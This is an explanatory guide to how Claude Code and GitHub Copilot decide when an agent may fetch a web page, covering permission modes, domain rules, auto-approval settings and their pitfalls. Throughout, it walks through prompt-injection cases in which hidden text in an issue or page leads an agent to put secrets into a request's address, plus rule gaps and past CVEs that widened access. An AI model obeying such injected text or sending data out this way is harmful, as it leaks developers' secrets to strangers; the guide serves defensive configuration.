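# Permission prompts, domain rules and auto-approval for web fetches by coding agents

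## What can leave a developer's machine when a coding agent fetches a web page?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and calls tools to do software work. Given a task such as fixing a failing test, the model might open a source file, run the test, change a line and run the test again. Many developers run these agents on their own computers and with their own access, so the agent can often read private material such as unreleased code or a configuration file containing a database password.

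Coding agents also have a fetch tool for looking things up. It requests a web address and reads the reply. In Claude Code, this tool is called WebFetch. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the address can come from the user or from the model, for example from a list of search results. For most pages, the main model writes a question about the page, a separate model call reads the page to answer it, and the main model receives only the answer.

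When a coding agent fetches a web page, the developer's machine sends a message to whoever runs the site, because the server can't return the page until it receives a request for it.

### What an address carries

MDN's introduction for web developers, *What is a URL?*, compares a web address to a postal address. The domain name is the town, the path is the building, and the parameters are the apartment number. In discussions of web fetches, the domain name, which identifies the server, is usually called the host. The parameters come after a question mark and make up the query string.

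Suppose a project contains a secret key of 40 characters, here an invented one, and an agent requests this address:

`https://docs.example.com/search?q=EXAMPLE0KEY0EXAMPLE0KEY0EXAMPLE0KEY01234`

The IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, lays out the format of such a request in RFC 9110 (2022), its standard for HTTP. Stripped to its essentials, the message to the server looks like this:

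```
GET /search?q=EXAMPLE0KEY0EXAMPLE0KEY0EXAMPLE0KEY01234 HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
```

When a coding agent fetches a page, the site receives the host, path and query string of the address. Only the fragment, the text after a # sign that browsers use to jump to a place within a page, stays on the developer's machine. HTTPS protects the request from eavesdroppers on the way, but the site can still read all it receives because it has to decrypt the request to answer it.

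The key reaches the server even if the page doesn't exist. If the server has nothing at /search, it returns an error, and a developer who glances at the agent's log sees a failed lookup. Many servers log every requested address, so the IETF calls it unwise to put anything sensitive in an address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which someone tricks a model into loading an address with private data in the query, then reads the data from the server's log. The user may notice nothing, since the request can happen in the background, for example when the program loads an image.

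How much fits? The example address is 74 characters long, of which the key takes 40 and everything else 34. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025)

A blog post whose author inspected the program as it ran puts WebFetch's limit on address length at about 2,000 characters. After 34 characters of overhead, that leaves room for 49 keys of 40 characters each, or roughly fifty lines of code at 40 characters a line (fewer in practice, because a space or a line break usually takes up three characters in an address). The IETF recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which would hold 199 keys. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a stricter tool, for developers who build their own programs on Claude, with a cap of 250 characters, which is still enough for five keys. A length limit therefore slows down the theft of a large source file but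 does very little to protect a password, and an agent can always make a second request.

The HTTP standard classes GET, the ordinary method for requesting a page, as "safe" because it doesn't ask the server to change anything, not because it protects confidentiality. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users of the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, can restrict the agent to GET and two similar methods. This blocks POST, the usual way to upload data and the largest route for sending it out, but a GET request can still carry data in its query string.

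Even when the URL contains nothing sensitive, a fetch reveals a few smaller details. The site's operator can see the request's IP address. WebFetch also sends a header that begins with "Claude-User", so the operator can tell that the visitor is an agent and could in principle serve it a different page than a person would get.

A developer's data can go to the maker of the model as well as to the fetched site. Claude Code runs locally, but Anthropic states that it sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network, because the model runs elsewhere. Any file the model reads has therefore already left the machine, even if the agent never fetches a page. Claude Code also sends Anthropic the host name of each page it fetches, to check the domain, unless an administrator turns the check off. A contract and a retention policy cover these transfers. The operator of an arbitrary website has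 no such agreement with the developer, and the controls on fetching exist mainly because of such operators.

### How a leak comes about

An agent sometimes puts a key in a web address by mistake. If it looks up an error message by pasting it into a search address, it sends everything in the message, including any key. Vendors worry more about prompt injection, where the model treats text in a file, issue or web page as an instruction although the user did not write it. Such text can lead the agent to put a key in an address. The model receives the user's request and the material it works on as text in the same context, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences carry the user's authority.

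OpenAI's example for Codex starts with an ordinary request to fix a bug that someone has reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The bug report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the description of the latest code change to a stranger's server. (In this example the data leaves through a shell command, but a fetch could do the same job.)

An attack of this kind requires untrusted text in the model's context, an agent that can read something private, and an outgoing request. Anthropic warns against the same combination, advising against enabling its API fetch tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

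It is hard to keep untrusted text away from a coding agent, because its work includes reading bug reports and the instructions that come with other people's software. The agent usually has access to private data too. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves sensitive actions, but the file-reading tool needs permission only outside the project folder. The model can therefore read a secret key in a configuration file next to the code without a prompt, unless the user has written a rule that blocks that file.

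A fetch permission controls the outgoing request. If the user refuses the fetch, that request doesn't send the key, even though the model has already read both the hostile text and the key. This protection is limited. The injected instructions remain in the context and can influence what the agent does next, and an agent that is allowed to run shell commands has other ways to reach the web.

Anthropic's API tool also limits the model to fetching addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results. A model that has read the key therefore cannot write a new address containing it and then fetch that address. Willison (2025), a software developer, judged this the tool's most protective restriction against common attacks. He also noted that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, and the tool accepts addresses from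 there. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. WebFetch in Claude Code is less restrictive because the model can supply the address.

### The reply is a different risk

The reply carries a risk separate from the request's, because the page may contain a prompt injection. The two risks don't always occur together. If a request carries secrets to an attacker's server, they leak as soon as it arrives, even if the page that comes back is blank and harmless to read. A large, reputable code-sharing site is an unlikely place to send stolen keys by accident, but anyone with an account may have written the text on the page.

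Before ChatGPT loads a link automatically, OpenAI checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. An address with a newly inserted key will almost certainly fail the check, and the system then tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. In a later description of the same mechanism, OpenAI says that the user sees the information that would be transmitted and has to confirm. The check covers only the address, and OpenAI says it does not guarantee that the page's content is trustworthy.

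Copilot's built-in fetch tool has the same gap for incoming content. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, approving an address permits contact with the site, but the user gets no separate prompt to review the response before the model uses it. Microsoft advises treating the returned text as data, never as authorization for an unrelated action. This advice is sound for a person reviewing the agent's next step, but the model reads the page first.

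In Claude Code, a separate model call reads the fetched page and gives the main model an answer instead of the raw page. Anthropic lists this among its safeguards against prompt injection. It probably filters out much of the hostile text a page might contain, but the model that writes the answer has read that text, so the answer can still carry some of its influence to the main model.

The two risks can occur in sequence, with the reply to one fetch supplying the instructions and the next fetch carrying the data out. A developer who approves a fetch of a harmless-looking documentation page may be letting in text that affects the address of the next request.

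### The controls

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 ask the user to approve actions as they come up, 16 let the user set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges, and 14 accept written rules. Coding agents apply these approaches to web fetches through four controls.

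A permission prompt is a dialog that pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. A domain rule is a saved setting that allows a fetch, refuses it, or triggers a prompt, based on the host in the address. A permission mode determines who decides about the agent's calls in general: the user, a second model (the reviewing model), or nobody (auto-approve mode, often called yolo mode). A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

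With default settings, these controls don't always provide the protection their names suggest. Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in VS Code now start with a model reviewing permissions, so most fetches there produce no prompt. Copilot's sandbox allows outbound network traffic by default. A domain rule checks only the host, which in the example above is docs.example.com whether or not the query contains the key.

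## When does Claude Code ask before fetching a page?

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before fetching a page unless the user's rules already allow or block the fetch, or the host is on a built-in list of documentation sites. It also asks in acceptEdits mode, although that mode lets the agent edit project files without asking. Many users never see these prompts because their sessions start in auto mode, where the reviewing model decides. Anthropic extended that default to every plan and provider in version 2.1.283. To get the prompts back, a user can press Shift+Tab to switch to Manual mode or start the program with `claude --permission-mode manual`.

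Saved rules can change the outcome in any of these modes, and Claude Code checks them in a fixed order. Suppose a session is in Manual mode and the model wants to fetch this address:

`https://docs.example.com/search?q=pagination`

### The order of the checks

Before each tool call, Claude Code first runs any PreToolUse hooks, which are commands the user has registered to run at that point. A hook can refuse the fetch, force a prompt, or let the fetch go ahead without one. A refusal stops the call, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules after an approval.

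Claude Code checks deny rules next. If one matches docs.example.com, the fetch fails without a prompt in every permission mode. Claude Code then looks for a matching ask rule. If it finds one, it prompts the user, even if the hook approved the call.

Anthropic lists the permission mode as the next step and the allow rules after it. For a fetch, this order matters only in bypassPermissions mode, which approves the call before Claude Code checks the allow rules. In the other modes, a matching allow rule lets the fetch run, and the mode decides only what happens when no rule matches. In the example, no rule matches and the session is in Manual mode, so Claude Code asks the user.

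The table applies the same order to a host that isn't on the built-in list, in each of the six modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In plan mode, the agent researches and proposes changes before making any. The dontAsk mode is for scripts and other runs with nobody there to answer prompts.

| Permission mode | No rule matches the host | An ask rule matches the host |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Prompt | Prompt |
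| acceptEdits | Prompt | Prompt |
| plan | The reviewing model decides, where auto mode is available | Prompt |
| auto | The reviewing model decides | Prompt |
| dontAsk | Refused | Refused |
| bypassPermissions | Runs | Prompt |

In auto mode, a call that matches an allow rule runs immediately, without going to the reviewing model. Claude Code sets aside some broad allow rules when a session enters auto mode, such as a rule that allows every shell command, but Anthropic doesn't list domain rules among them. Fetches from a host that a developer allowed months ago in Manual mode therefore skip the review.

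Claude Code applies the rules in ordinary code, without involving the model. A prompt injection can cause the model to request a bad address, but it can't stop a deny rule from matching. Developers can leave standing instructions for the model in a file called CLAUDE.md, such as "only fetch our own documentation". These influence what the model tries to fetch but, according to Anthropic, don't change what Claude Code permits.

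The one exception to deny rules is that a mod, an add-on the user installs, can sometimes overturn them, because it can answer a permission check after the hooks have run. By default, a mod can't overturn a deny rule on a machine with managed settings, which an administrator deploys, or in a session with a Team or Enterprise login. It can on an individual developer's machine with neither of these, so anyone relying on a deny rule there should know what mods they have installed.

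### Why a narrow allow rule can't make an exception

Suppose a developer wants the agent to read the company's documentation and nothing else on the web. The obvious way to write this is to refuse everything and then allow the one host:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["WebFetch(domain:*)"],
    "allow": ["WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)"]
  }
}
```

With these settings, the agent can't fetch anything, including the documentation. Claude Code checks the deny rules before the allow rules and stops at the first match. Because `domain:*` matches docs.example.com, Claude Code never reaches the allow rule, even though that rule is more specific. If the developer moves the broad rule from `deny` to `ask`, it still overrides the allow rule, so every fetch brings up a prompt, including those from docs.example.com.

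A narrow deny rule can make an exception to a broad allow rule. The agent can then fetch from everywhere except the denied host, because Claude Code checks deny rules first.

The developer in the example can get what they wanted by deleting the deny rule and keeping the allow rule. In Manual mode, Claude Code then loads the documentation without a prompt and asks before fetching from other hosts. In dontAsk mode, it refuses those other hosts. Sites on the built-in list presumably still load in dontAsk mode, because that mode permits whatever needs no approval in Manual mode. A strict allowlist would therefore also need deny rules for those sites.

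Checking deny rules first makes sense because rules can come from the developer's own settings, the project's settings and the organization's managed settings, and a deny rule in any of them blocks an allow rule in any other. I can see why this would annoy someone used to systems where the most specific rule wins, but in such a system a developer who clicked "don't ask again" for one host could undo a company-wide refusal without noticing. When someone gets the deny-first order wrong, the fetch usually fails or triggers an extra prompt, which is safer than an unwanted fetch.

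### How to write a domain rule

A domain rule is written as the tool's name and a host, as in `WebFetch(domain:example.com)`. Claude Code compares that host with the one in the requested URL, ignoring case and any trailing dot. The table shows which hosts each form of rule matches.

| Host in the address | `domain:example.com` | `domain:*.example.com` | `domain:example.*` | `domain:*` | `WebFetch` alone |
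|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| docs.example.com | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| a.b.example.com | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| example.org | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| example.evil.com | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| example.com.evil.com | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

People are most likely to make mistakes with the patterns in the top two rows. `example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains, and `*.example.com` doesn't cover `example.com` itself, so a rule for the whole site takes two entries. Forgetting one in the allow list causes an extra prompt, while forgetting one in the deny list leaves part of the site reachable.

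In the fifth row, the wildcard can't match past a dot, so the asterisk in `example.*` can stand for "org" but not for "evil.com". The limit exists because whoever registers evil.com can create any name that ends in .evil.com, including example.evil.com. They can't create a name that ends in .example.com, so a wildcard at the front can safely cover any number of levels, as long as the owner of example.com doesn't give subdomains to strangers (many hosting services do). When the wildcard is at the end, the fixed part comes first, and anyone can copy it into a name under their own domain.

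Anthropic says that stopping at the dot keeps a trailing wildcard from matching domains that an attacker could register. I think this overstates the protection, because `example.*` still matches the name "example" under every one-part ending, and few companies own their name under all of them. An attacker could register an unclaimed one, and the agent could then contact that host without a prompt. It is safer to list the two or three hosts that the agent needs.

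Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code had a similar flaw. It checked only whether a host started with a name on its own list of trusted sites. According to Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052*, an entry on a public vulnerability, an attacker could have registered a domain such as modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com to pass for modelcontextprotocol.io.

Wildcards in fetch rules need Claude Code version 2.1.172 or later, released in June 2026. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.171 to v2.1.172 Major Updates* (2026) describes the change as a fix, because allow, deny and ask rules like `*.example.com` had not been matching subdomains. In older versions, an allow rule with a wildcard leads to more prompts than expected, and a deny rule with a wildcard looks correct in the settings file but blocks no subdomains.

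`WebFetch(domain:*)` and `WebFetch` alone match the same hosts but have different effects. As a deny rule, the bare name removes the tool from the model's context, while a rule with a domain leaves the tool there and blocks each matching call. Only the `domain:` form also changes which hosts sandboxed shell commands can reach, so a developer can allow the bare name to permit all fetches without loosening the sandbox. Unlike a bare `WebFetch` deny rule, one for `domain:*` also stops the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude Code publishes on claude.ai.

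Rules can match the domain of a web address but not the rest of it. Deny and ask rules can match the parameters of some tool calls, but Anthropic excludes the address that WebFetch receives. A developer therefore can't use rules to allow docs.example.com/guide while refusing docs.example.com/search, or to refuse addresses with query strings. A hook can do both because it's a program that receives the details of the call.

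### Sites that Claude Code approves in advance

Claude Code fetches from a built-in set of documentation domains without asking. Sonatype's examples include docs.python.org, which hosts the Python manual, and modelcontextprotocol.io. This is sensible because looking up functions in official manuals is among the most common things coding agents do on the web, and a prompt for each lookup would add little. The risk depends on who can put content on the approved host. Miggo's *CVE 2026 54316* covers a flaw that arose because the list included all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish.

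Users can override the list with a deny rule, which blocks a domain, or an ask rule, which brings the prompt back. According to the changelog on claudekit, versions before 2.1.162 didn't apply users' fetch rules, including deny rules, to the built-in domains.

### What the prompt offers

If the host is not on the list and no rule matches, Claude Code pauses and shows the user what the model is about to do. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives three possible answers:

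- "Yes" approves this fetch only. The next one brings up another prompt, even if it goes to the same domain.
- "Yes, and don't ask again for" the named domain approves the fetch and saves an allow rule.
- "No, and tell Claude what to do differently" refuses the fetch.

Fetch prompts offer fewer options than other prompts in Claude Code. They don't let the user press Tab to attach a comment to a yes or a no, such as "use the copy in the docs folder instead", as most other prompts do, including those for shell commands and file edits. They also don't offer to switch the session to auto mode, as prompts for shell commands can.

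I think the most important missing option is approval for the current session. When a user allows file edits for longer than one action, the approval ends with the session. For a fetch, the user can approve a single page or save a permanent rule for the domain. A developer whose agent needs ten pages from the same site can answer ten prompts or save the rule, and most people will probably save the rule by the third page. Users also can't approve only part of a site from the prompt, because domain rules don't support that.

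Claude Code also hides the second answer, which saves a permission rule, when an organization makes its managed settings the only source of such rules.

### What "don't ask again" saves

If the user chooses the second answer for the example address, Claude Code adds this rule to a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)"]
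  }
}
```

The user approved a search for "pagination", but the saved rule contains only the host. It covers every page on docs.example.com and every query string the model might add later. It doesn't cover example.com or any other subdomain.

In a git repository, Claude Code keeps the file at the repository's root, and the rule applies to all later sessions in that repository, including those that start in a subfolder. The rule also applies in the repository's worktrees, which are extra working copies for working on several branches at once, but not in other repositories. Outside a repository, and on Windows, Claude Code may keep the file somewhere else. A developer who wants a rule in all projects has to put it in the user settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`.

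The `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it comes from, and can also delete rules. A deletion takes effect from the model's next tool call. The list is worth reviewing occasionally, since a saved rule stops the prompt from appearing and the developer may forget the rule exists.

A repository can also include its own allow rules in `.claude/settings.json`, so a stranger's project could try to approve fetches to a stranger's server. Claude Code therefore doesn't apply these rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. Deny and ask rules from the repository apply right away, since they can only restrict the agent. Allow rules in the local settings file normally apply without this step because the file belongs to the user, but if git tracks the file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and waits for trust.

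This protection works only if someone reads the list in the dialog. Scripted runs with `claude -p` never show the dialog, and Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules in a folder that nobody has trusted.

### What happens after approval

After a fetch is approved, Claude Code still checks the domain with Anthropic before sending the request, even if an allow rule matches. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* shows a reply from this check, which contains the domain and whether Claude Code can fetch it. The post suggests that the check may use a list of malicious domains, but could not determine the criteria. Claude Code also changes http to https in the address and removes any username or password.

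When the page arrives, WebFetch converts it from HTML to Markdown, a plainer text format, and cuts off anything beyond a fixed length. A small, fast model then uses this text to answer a question from the main model. In the example, the question might be which parameters control pagination, and the main model would get back a few sentences about them.

The answer can mislead because it may omit parts of the page that the question didn't cover, such as a warning at the bottom. Anthropic calls the process "lossy by design" and suggests fetching again with a more specific question. In the terminal, Ctrl+O shows the question and the answer, so a developer can check what the main model received from the page.

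From version 2.1.287, Claude Code can use a helper agent called web-fetch for users who sign in with a claude.ai account. The main model gives the helper the address and the question, and the helper calls WebFetch, reads the page and reports back. The user's fetch rules and hooks also apply to the helper, so a deny rule still blocks the fetch. If a prompt appears in the terminal, its title is "Fetch · from the web-fetch agent".

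WebFetch caches each response for 15 minutes by default. Fetching the same address again within that time is faster, but if the page has changed, the agent may get the old version.

WebFetch automatically follows redirects within the same host. If it also followed redirects to other hosts, approval for one host could lead to a request to any other. Instead, it stops and returns a short text with the original address and the new one. To fetch the new address, the model has to make a second WebFetch call, which goes through the hooks, rules and permission mode like any other.

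If docs.example.com redirects to help.example.org, for instance, the developer's saved rule doesn't match the new host, so Claude Code prompts again in Manual mode. The second prompt is for a different host, whose address came from the first server, though a busy developer may mistake it for a repeat of the first prompt.

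## When does GitHub Copilot ask before fetching a page?

At its default permission level, Copilot asks before it contacts a site that the user hasn't approved. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, currently contains two versions of the agent, and only the older one asks again before the model reads the page. Developers can also use the agent in the terminal, as Copilot CLI.

VS Code calls these versions harnesses. A harness coordinates the model, context and tools that an agent uses, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*. The older Local harness runs as part of an editor window and stops when that window closes. The Copilot harness runs in a separate process called the Agent Host and shares its core software with other Copilot products. Both can run on the developer's own machine, even though only one is called Local.

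The choice of model doesn't affect the prompts. A developer who picks a Claude model in a Copilot harness session still gets Copilot's prompts, not Claude Code's. VS Code also offers separate Claude and Codex harnesses, which have their own permission modes. The chat title in the editor starts with the name of the harness in use.

### Two decisions in the Local harness

When an agent in the Local harness tries to fetch a page such as `https://docs.example.com/search?q=pagination` and the user has saved no approvals, VS Code first shows the address and prompts the user to approve contacting it. If the user agrees, the fetch tool requests the page. VS Code then prompts the user to approve adding the content to the conversation.

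VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls these steps request approval and response approval. Request approval guards against data leaving the machine, and response approval guards against prompt injection in the fetched page.

The second step arrived on November 12, 2025, in the release described in VS Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025). The same release extended the step to any MCP server tool that declares it deals with outside data. MCP servers are add-on programs that give an agent more tools.

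VS Code keeps asking about responses from a domain even after a user has approved all future requests to it. VS Code's *Use tools in chat* explains why with the example of GitHub, a well-known site where users write the issues and comments.

VS Code's Trusted Domains list affects only the first step. The agent can contact a listed domain without a prompt, but the user still has to review the response. The editor also uses this list to decide when to warn someone who clicks a link to an outside site, so a developer who trusted a domain to stop that warning has also approved the agent's requests to it, perhaps without realizing. The check once had a flaw in how it parsed trusted addresses, which GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes as a data leak.

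The first prompt is much easier to answer well than the second. An address usually fits on a line or two, and a 40-character key in it looks odd to anyone who reads the whole address. For the second prompt, the user may have to notice one paragraph addressed to the model in a documentation page of thousands of words. VS Code lets users save an automatic answer to either prompt, for one address or a whole domain.

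### How to write rules in chat.tools.urls.autoApprove

VS Code stores these automatic answers in a setting called `chat.tools.urls.autoApprove`, which developers can also edit by hand. Each entry pairs an address or a pattern with a value. The value `true` approves both steps and `false` approves neither. To treat the steps differently, a developer gives `approveRequest` and `approveResponse` their own values:

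```json
{
  "chat.tools.urls.autoApprove": {
    "https://docs.example.com/changelog": false,
    "https://*.example.org/*": true,
    "https://docs.example.com/guide/*": {
      "approveRequest": true,
      "approveResponse": false
    }
  }
}
```

The first entry is an exact address. The second has a wildcard for the subdomain and another for the path, so it covers every page on every subdomain of example.org. The third covers one section of the documentation site, which a Claude Code domain rule can't do. In the Local harness, and with neither site on the Trusted Domains list, these entries have the following effects:

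| Address | Contact the site? | Let the model read the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/guide/paging` | Yes, without asking | Asks |
| `https://docs.example.com/guide/EXAMPLE0KEY0EXAMPLE0KEY` | Yes, without asking | Asks |
| `https://docs.example.com/search?q=pagination` | Asks (no entry matches) | Asks |
| `https://docs.example.com/changelog` | Asks | Asks |
| `https://wiki.example.org/setup` | Yes, without asking | Yes, without asking |

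The wildcard in the second row's path pattern matches any text, so a URL can contain a key after `/guide/` as easily as after a question mark. Path patterns are more useful for controlling responses. If a company writes the pages under `/guide` and strangers write the ones under `/forum`, a developer can accept responses from the first and review those from the second. Only an exact address is meant to prevent the model from adding its own text.

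The opposite combination, with `approveRequest` false and `approveResponse` true, suits a site such as a supplier's reference manual, where the developer trusts the pages but the operator shouldn't receive private data. The developer checks each URL before Copilot requests it, but doesn't have to review the page before the model uses it.

The value `false` turns off automatic approval, so the user sees a prompt and can still approve the fetch. The terminal setting uses the same values, and VS Code's documentation says that a `false` rule there requires approval and doesn't block the command. A developer who sets a file-sharing site to `false` expecting to ban it will only get a prompt, and global auto-approval removes that prompt too.

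An entry with `false` is most useful as an exception to a broader `true`, for example to restore the prompt for one subdomain of example.org. In terminal rules, `false` overrides `true`. VS Code's description of the URL setting gives no precedence for two entries that match the same address, so such an exception is worth testing before you rely on it.

To enforce a block that developers can't override at a prompt, administrators can use group policies that control which domains agents can reach. GitHub (2026) announced these policies as part of the VS Code releases of April 2026.

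### What changes with the Copilot harness

VS Code has deprecated the Local harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. In the Copilot harness, the user approves contact with the host, and the host's reply then goes to the model without a second approval prompt.

In a post dated November 18, 2026, the VS Code Blog said that data and user feedback had guided the change of harness. VS Code lists the benefits as more consistent behavior across Copilot products, sessions that developers can continue on another interface or machine, and work that carries on after the editor window closes. These are good reasons for the change, but they are unrelated to the risk from web content.

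Nothing equivalent replaces the response prompt. Microsoft instead advises users to keep saved approvals narrow, inspect what tools receive and return, and not approve a follow-up request just because a page contains instructions to make it. The last precaution can help because a hostile page often needs a second action to do damage, and that action may trigger its own prompt. No prompt appears if the user has already approved the host that the page sends the agent to. Users can also choose Assisted permissions, where a model assesses each tool call, but this doesn't give them a chance to read the page.

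Losing the response prompt removes a real safeguard for people who read each page before accepting it. Many users probably accepted pages without reading them, since checking whole pages for hidden instructions is tedious, and they lose very little. Even so, the response prompt was the only one that stopped a page before the model had read it. Claude Code has no such prompt either, but it puts a separate model call between the raw page and the main model.

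Developers may miss this change because their existing settings can carry over. VS Code applies the user's URL settings to the Agent Host on the same machine, so an entry for `https://docs.example.com/guide/*` may still have `approveRequest` set to true and `approveResponse` set to false. With this entry, the agent in the Local harness fetches the page and then shows it to the user for review. The Copilot harness has no response prompt, so the model reads the page without that review. Developers who approved requests freely because they planned to review the responses should recheck those entries.

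VS Code copies only the user's own settings in this way, not those of a workspace (the project folder open in the editor). A team that keeps approvals in workspace settings will see prompts again after moving to the Copilot harness, but this also prevents a downloaded project from using its workspace settings to approve hosts there.

If an organization's policy requires the new Copilot harness, opening an old Local conversation can transfer it automatically. Developers can also transfer a Local session themselves, which carries over the conversation history, including any web content the model has already read.

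Until the removal, a developer whose organization permits it can keep the Local harness with these experimental settings:

```json
{
  "chat.editor.localAgent.enabled": true,
  "chat.defaultToCopilotHarness": false,
  "chat.editor.preferCopilotHarness": false
}
```

Administrators have their own temporary switch, `vscode.temporaryDefaultToLocalHarness`, from version 1.142. The old harness is less secure because it doesn't enforce some sandbox and permission rules that the Copilot harness does, and VS Code tells administrators to review this before they use the switch. A company that relies on those rules probably shouldn't give them up to keep the response prompt, which will be gone within months anyway.

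### Once, for this session, or always

When the Copilot harness does ask about a fetch, the user can approve it for three lengths of time:

| Choice | What it approves | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow Once | This fetch | Until the fetch is done |
| Allow in this session | The scheme and host in the prompt | The current session, even if the user closes the window and resumes later |
| Always allow | The scheme and host in the prompt | All future sessions on the same Agent Host, including after a restart |

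The scheme is the part of the address before the colon, usually https or http. Approving `https://example.com` doesn't approve `http://example.com` or `https://sub.example.com`. The scheme matters because http connections aren't encrypted. Claude Code avoids the issue by switching http addresses to https.

Within one scheme and host, the approval covers every page and any query string, like a saved domain rule in Claude Code.

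The session option, which Claude Code's fetch prompt lacks, spares the user repeated prompts without creating a permanent rule. Allow Once is the default, so a user has to open a menu to grant anything broader. Microsoft warns that closing the window doesn't withdraw a session approval, so it may still apply when someone resumes the session a week later.

"Always allow" adds an entry to `chat.tools.urls.autoApprove` in the user's settings, not the project's, so an approval given in a personal project also applies in a repository containing an employer's unreleased code. The entry automatically approves requests but not responses, so in a Local session VS Code would still ask about the response.

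Remote sessions, where the agent works on another machine, keep their own list of approvals. VS Code doesn't send local settings to the remote machine, and choosing "always allow" there doesn't change anything locally. Deleting an approval on a laptop therefore doesn't remove the same approval from a server.

In VS Code's Command Palette, "Chat: Manage Tool Approval" lets the user review and change individual approvals, and "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations" clears all the saved ones. A user can also set a tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`, which removes the automatic approval options from its dialog. This setting is less dependable in the new harness. Microsoft notes that when an organization sets a tool to `false` by policy, a Copilot session doesn't necessarily make a person confirm each call.

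All of this applies at the default level, Manual permissions. Sessions in a separate worktree, which developers can start from VS Code's Agents window, always run at the Allow all level, so they fetch pages without asking. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's own files, but it doesn't limit which sites the agent can contact or what else on the machine it can read.

### Copilot CLI

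Copilot CLI also asks only for permission to contact the site. GitHub says every URL requires approval by default, and its documentation for the tool doesn't describe a second approval step for the site's response.

The CLI reads files and searches the project without asking. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, it needs approval to request a URL, edit a file or run a destructive shell command. As in Claude Code, the model may therefore have read a secret before any prompt appears.

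Users can settle some of these decisions when they start the program:

- `--allow-url=docs.example.com` lets the agent contact that host without a prompt.
- `--deny-url=files.example.com` refuses the host, and it takes precedence over `--allow-url`.
- `--allow-all-urls` switches off the check on addresses altogether.

These choices apply only to the session that the user is starting. They are handy for scripts, where nobody is there to answer a prompt. This command lets the agent edit files and consult one documentation site:

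```
copilot -p "Update the pagination code to match the docs" --allow-tool='write' --allow-url=docs.example.com
```

A deny rule in Copilot CLI blocks the fetch, whereas `false` in VS Code's URL setting makes the editor ask the user. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, deny rules hold even if the user has started Copilot CLI with `--allow-all`.

The CLI accepts more precise patterns than a bare host name. GitHub gives these examples for `--allow-tool`, which takes URL permissions in the form `url(...)`:

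| Pattern | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `url(github.com)` | HTTPS addresses on github.com |
| `url(http://localhost:3000)` | A server on the developer's own machine, with this scheme and port |
| `url(https://*.github.com)` | Any subdomain of github.com, such as api.github.com |
| `url(https://docs.github.com/copilot/*)` | The Copilot section of GitHub's documentation |

A bare host name covers only HTTPS, and plain HTTP needs its own approval. Wildcards in URL patterns work only at the start of the host name and at the end of the path, so Copilot doesn't support a pattern such as `example.*`, which in Claude Code can match a domain that a stranger has registered. The path wildcard has the same weakness as in VS Code, since any text can follow `/copilot/`.

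URL permissions apply to the `web_fetch` tool and to some shell commands that use the network, although the CLI can miss URLs in commands. A developer who doesn't want the agent to look anything up can also hide the web tools from the model with `--excluded-tools='web_fetch, web_search'`, so it doesn't waste time trying to use them.

Users approve MCP tools by server and tool name, not by host. GitHub lists a built-in MCP server called fetch, which makes web requests. Approving such a tool for a whole session could open up far more of the web than approving one site, so approving each call separately is safer.

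### Where the CLI keeps permanent approvals

Copilot CLI can save a URL approval for the session or permanently. If the approval is permanent, the CLI adds the domain to the `allowedUrls` list in `~/.copilot/settings.json`.

The saved URL approval applies in every session, whichever project the developer is working on. By contrast, if a user approves a shell command with "don't ask again in this repo", the CLI saves that choice in another file, `permissions-config.json`, and applies it only in that repository. A developer used to this will expect URL approvals to stay with the project too. But if they approve a public code-sharing site while working on an open-source library, the agent can later contact the same site from a confidential repository without asking.

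Users can edit the list themselves and add a second one for refusals:

```json
{
  "allowedUrls": ["*.example.com"],
  "deniedUrls": ["files.example.com"]
}
```

With these entries, the agent can fetch from the subdomains of example.com without a prompt, except files.example.com, because denials take precedence. It asks before fetching from any other site. Both lists are empty by default. A bare host name in an allow pattern means HTTPS, so it may be wise to list the http address under `deniedUrls` as well.

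The `allowedUrls` and `deniedUrls` lists work only in the user's own file. A repository can include Copilot settings for everyone who works on it, but GitHub states that the CLI ignores any key outside a short list, which includes neither of these. A stranger's repository therefore can't use its settings file to approve the stranger's server. Claude Code does accept such rules from a repository once the user has trusted the folder. Copilot's stricter approach also prevents a team from sharing a list of forbidden sites through the repository's settings, even though such a list could only make the agent safer.

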